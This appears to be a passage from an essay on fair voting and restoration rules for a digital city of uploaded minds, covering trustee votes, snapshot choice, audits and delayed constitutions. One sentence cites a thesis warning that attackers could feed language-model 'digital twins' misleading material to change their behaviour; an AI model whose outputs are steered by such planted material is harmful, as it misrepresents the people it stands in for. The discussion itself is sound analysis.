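None of these voting rules helps someone who is still in storage, but a trustee could cast one vote for each stored mind according to its known views. In the archive example, 320 supporters and 180 opponents are awake, while 80 supporters and 420 opponents are in storage. Counting all of them gives 400 votes for and 600 against, the same as before the catastrophe. This assumes that every restored mind comes from its latest snapshot. If 60 of the opponents had instead been restored from older snapshots, made when they were still supporters, support would be 46 percent.

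It is hard to know how each person would vote on a new question. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis, tests whether "digital twins" built on language models can predict a person's preferences on proposals the person never evaluated. It also warns that attackers could feed a twin misleading material to change its behaviour.

Even honest mistakes would favour the restorer. Suppose the trustee correctly guesses the views of 80 percent of supporters and 80 percent of opponents. Most stored minds are opponents, so most of the mistakes count opponents as supporters, and support comes to 47 percent. If accuracy falls below about 71 percent, the policy passes.

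Asking the stored residents would be more accurate. If the digital city set aside 1,000 of its 100,000 places, it could wake all 900,000 stored residents for an hour each in about five and a half weeks. But an hour is a short time to absorb the news of an earthquake and understand a ballot, and some residents would beg not to go back into storage.

A version that uses fewer resources is a citizens' assembly of stored minds. The restorer could wake 50 of the 500, chosen by lot, let them study the question for a month, and then divide all 500 stored votes in the same proportions as the panel's votes. The final result would still be 40 percent on average, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. The 50 could stay awake afterwards, so nobody would have to return to storage.

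### Default rules for copies and snapshots

A simple default is to run only one copy of each mind until everyone has been restored. This prevents copying from adding to the bias and leaves room for more people, but it could slow the recovery. Fifty copies of the chip designer would take up 49 more of the first year's 100,000 places than one copy would. But if they increased hardware production by just 1 percent, they would create 1,000 places a year, so refusing them would leave more people in storage. The city could allow such exceptions for a stated job and a limited number of copies, while giving all copies of the same mind a single shared vote. The committee should also have to publish the expected gain in places, so that residents can later compare it with the actual gain.

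The natural default is to restore each person's latest snapshot, which prevents the choice of an earlier version who agrees with the restorer. If that snapshot has been corrupted, for example by a software fault that went on for months or by an attacker, the restorer would use the latest intact one. If the fault affected the whole city, everyone should go back to the same date, so that the restorer cannot choose a different date for each person.

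An auditor could check whether the restorer gave honest reasons for the exceptions. Suppose the restorer in the example says that damaged files forced the use of the 60 older snapshots. If the damage had struck the 500 revived minds at random, about 38 of the 60 would have been supporters. But all 60 were opponents who had once supported the policy, which chance could not plausibly explain.

### Waiting to write the constitution

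Bostrom and Shulman recommend against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could accidentally remove people's will to reverse them. For a restored city, this suggests that nobody should make lasting constitutional decisions until restoration is complete. Until then, the first residents would pass only temporary laws.

Delay also has drawbacks. A hardware manufacturer may want a ten-year contract before it builds a factory, and a temporary government may be unable to promise one. Some protections, above all the rule against deleting snapshots, have to be permanent from the start. The city would do best to adopt these protections before any catastrophe, while nobody knows who will be in storage.

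A city that can't wait could require a majority of everyone on the register, including people still in storage. In the archive example, a lasting change would need 501 votes out of 1,000. The 320 revived supporters could not pass one, even with the 60 minds from older snapshots. No trustee would have to guess how anyone would vote. But this rule counts every stored mind as a vote against change, so a restorer who liked the existing constitution could protect it by leaving its critics in storage.

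The city also has to define when restoration is complete. If it waits for the last resident, a committee can keep its temporary powers by leaving one snapshot in the archive. A threshold of 95 percent would prevent that. In the archive of 1,000, even if all 50 missing minds were opponents, the policy would still lose 400 to 550. But if a question divided residents 480 to 520, 50 missing minds from the larger side would reverse the result. For votes that close, the city would have to wait until the number of people still in storage was smaller than the margin.
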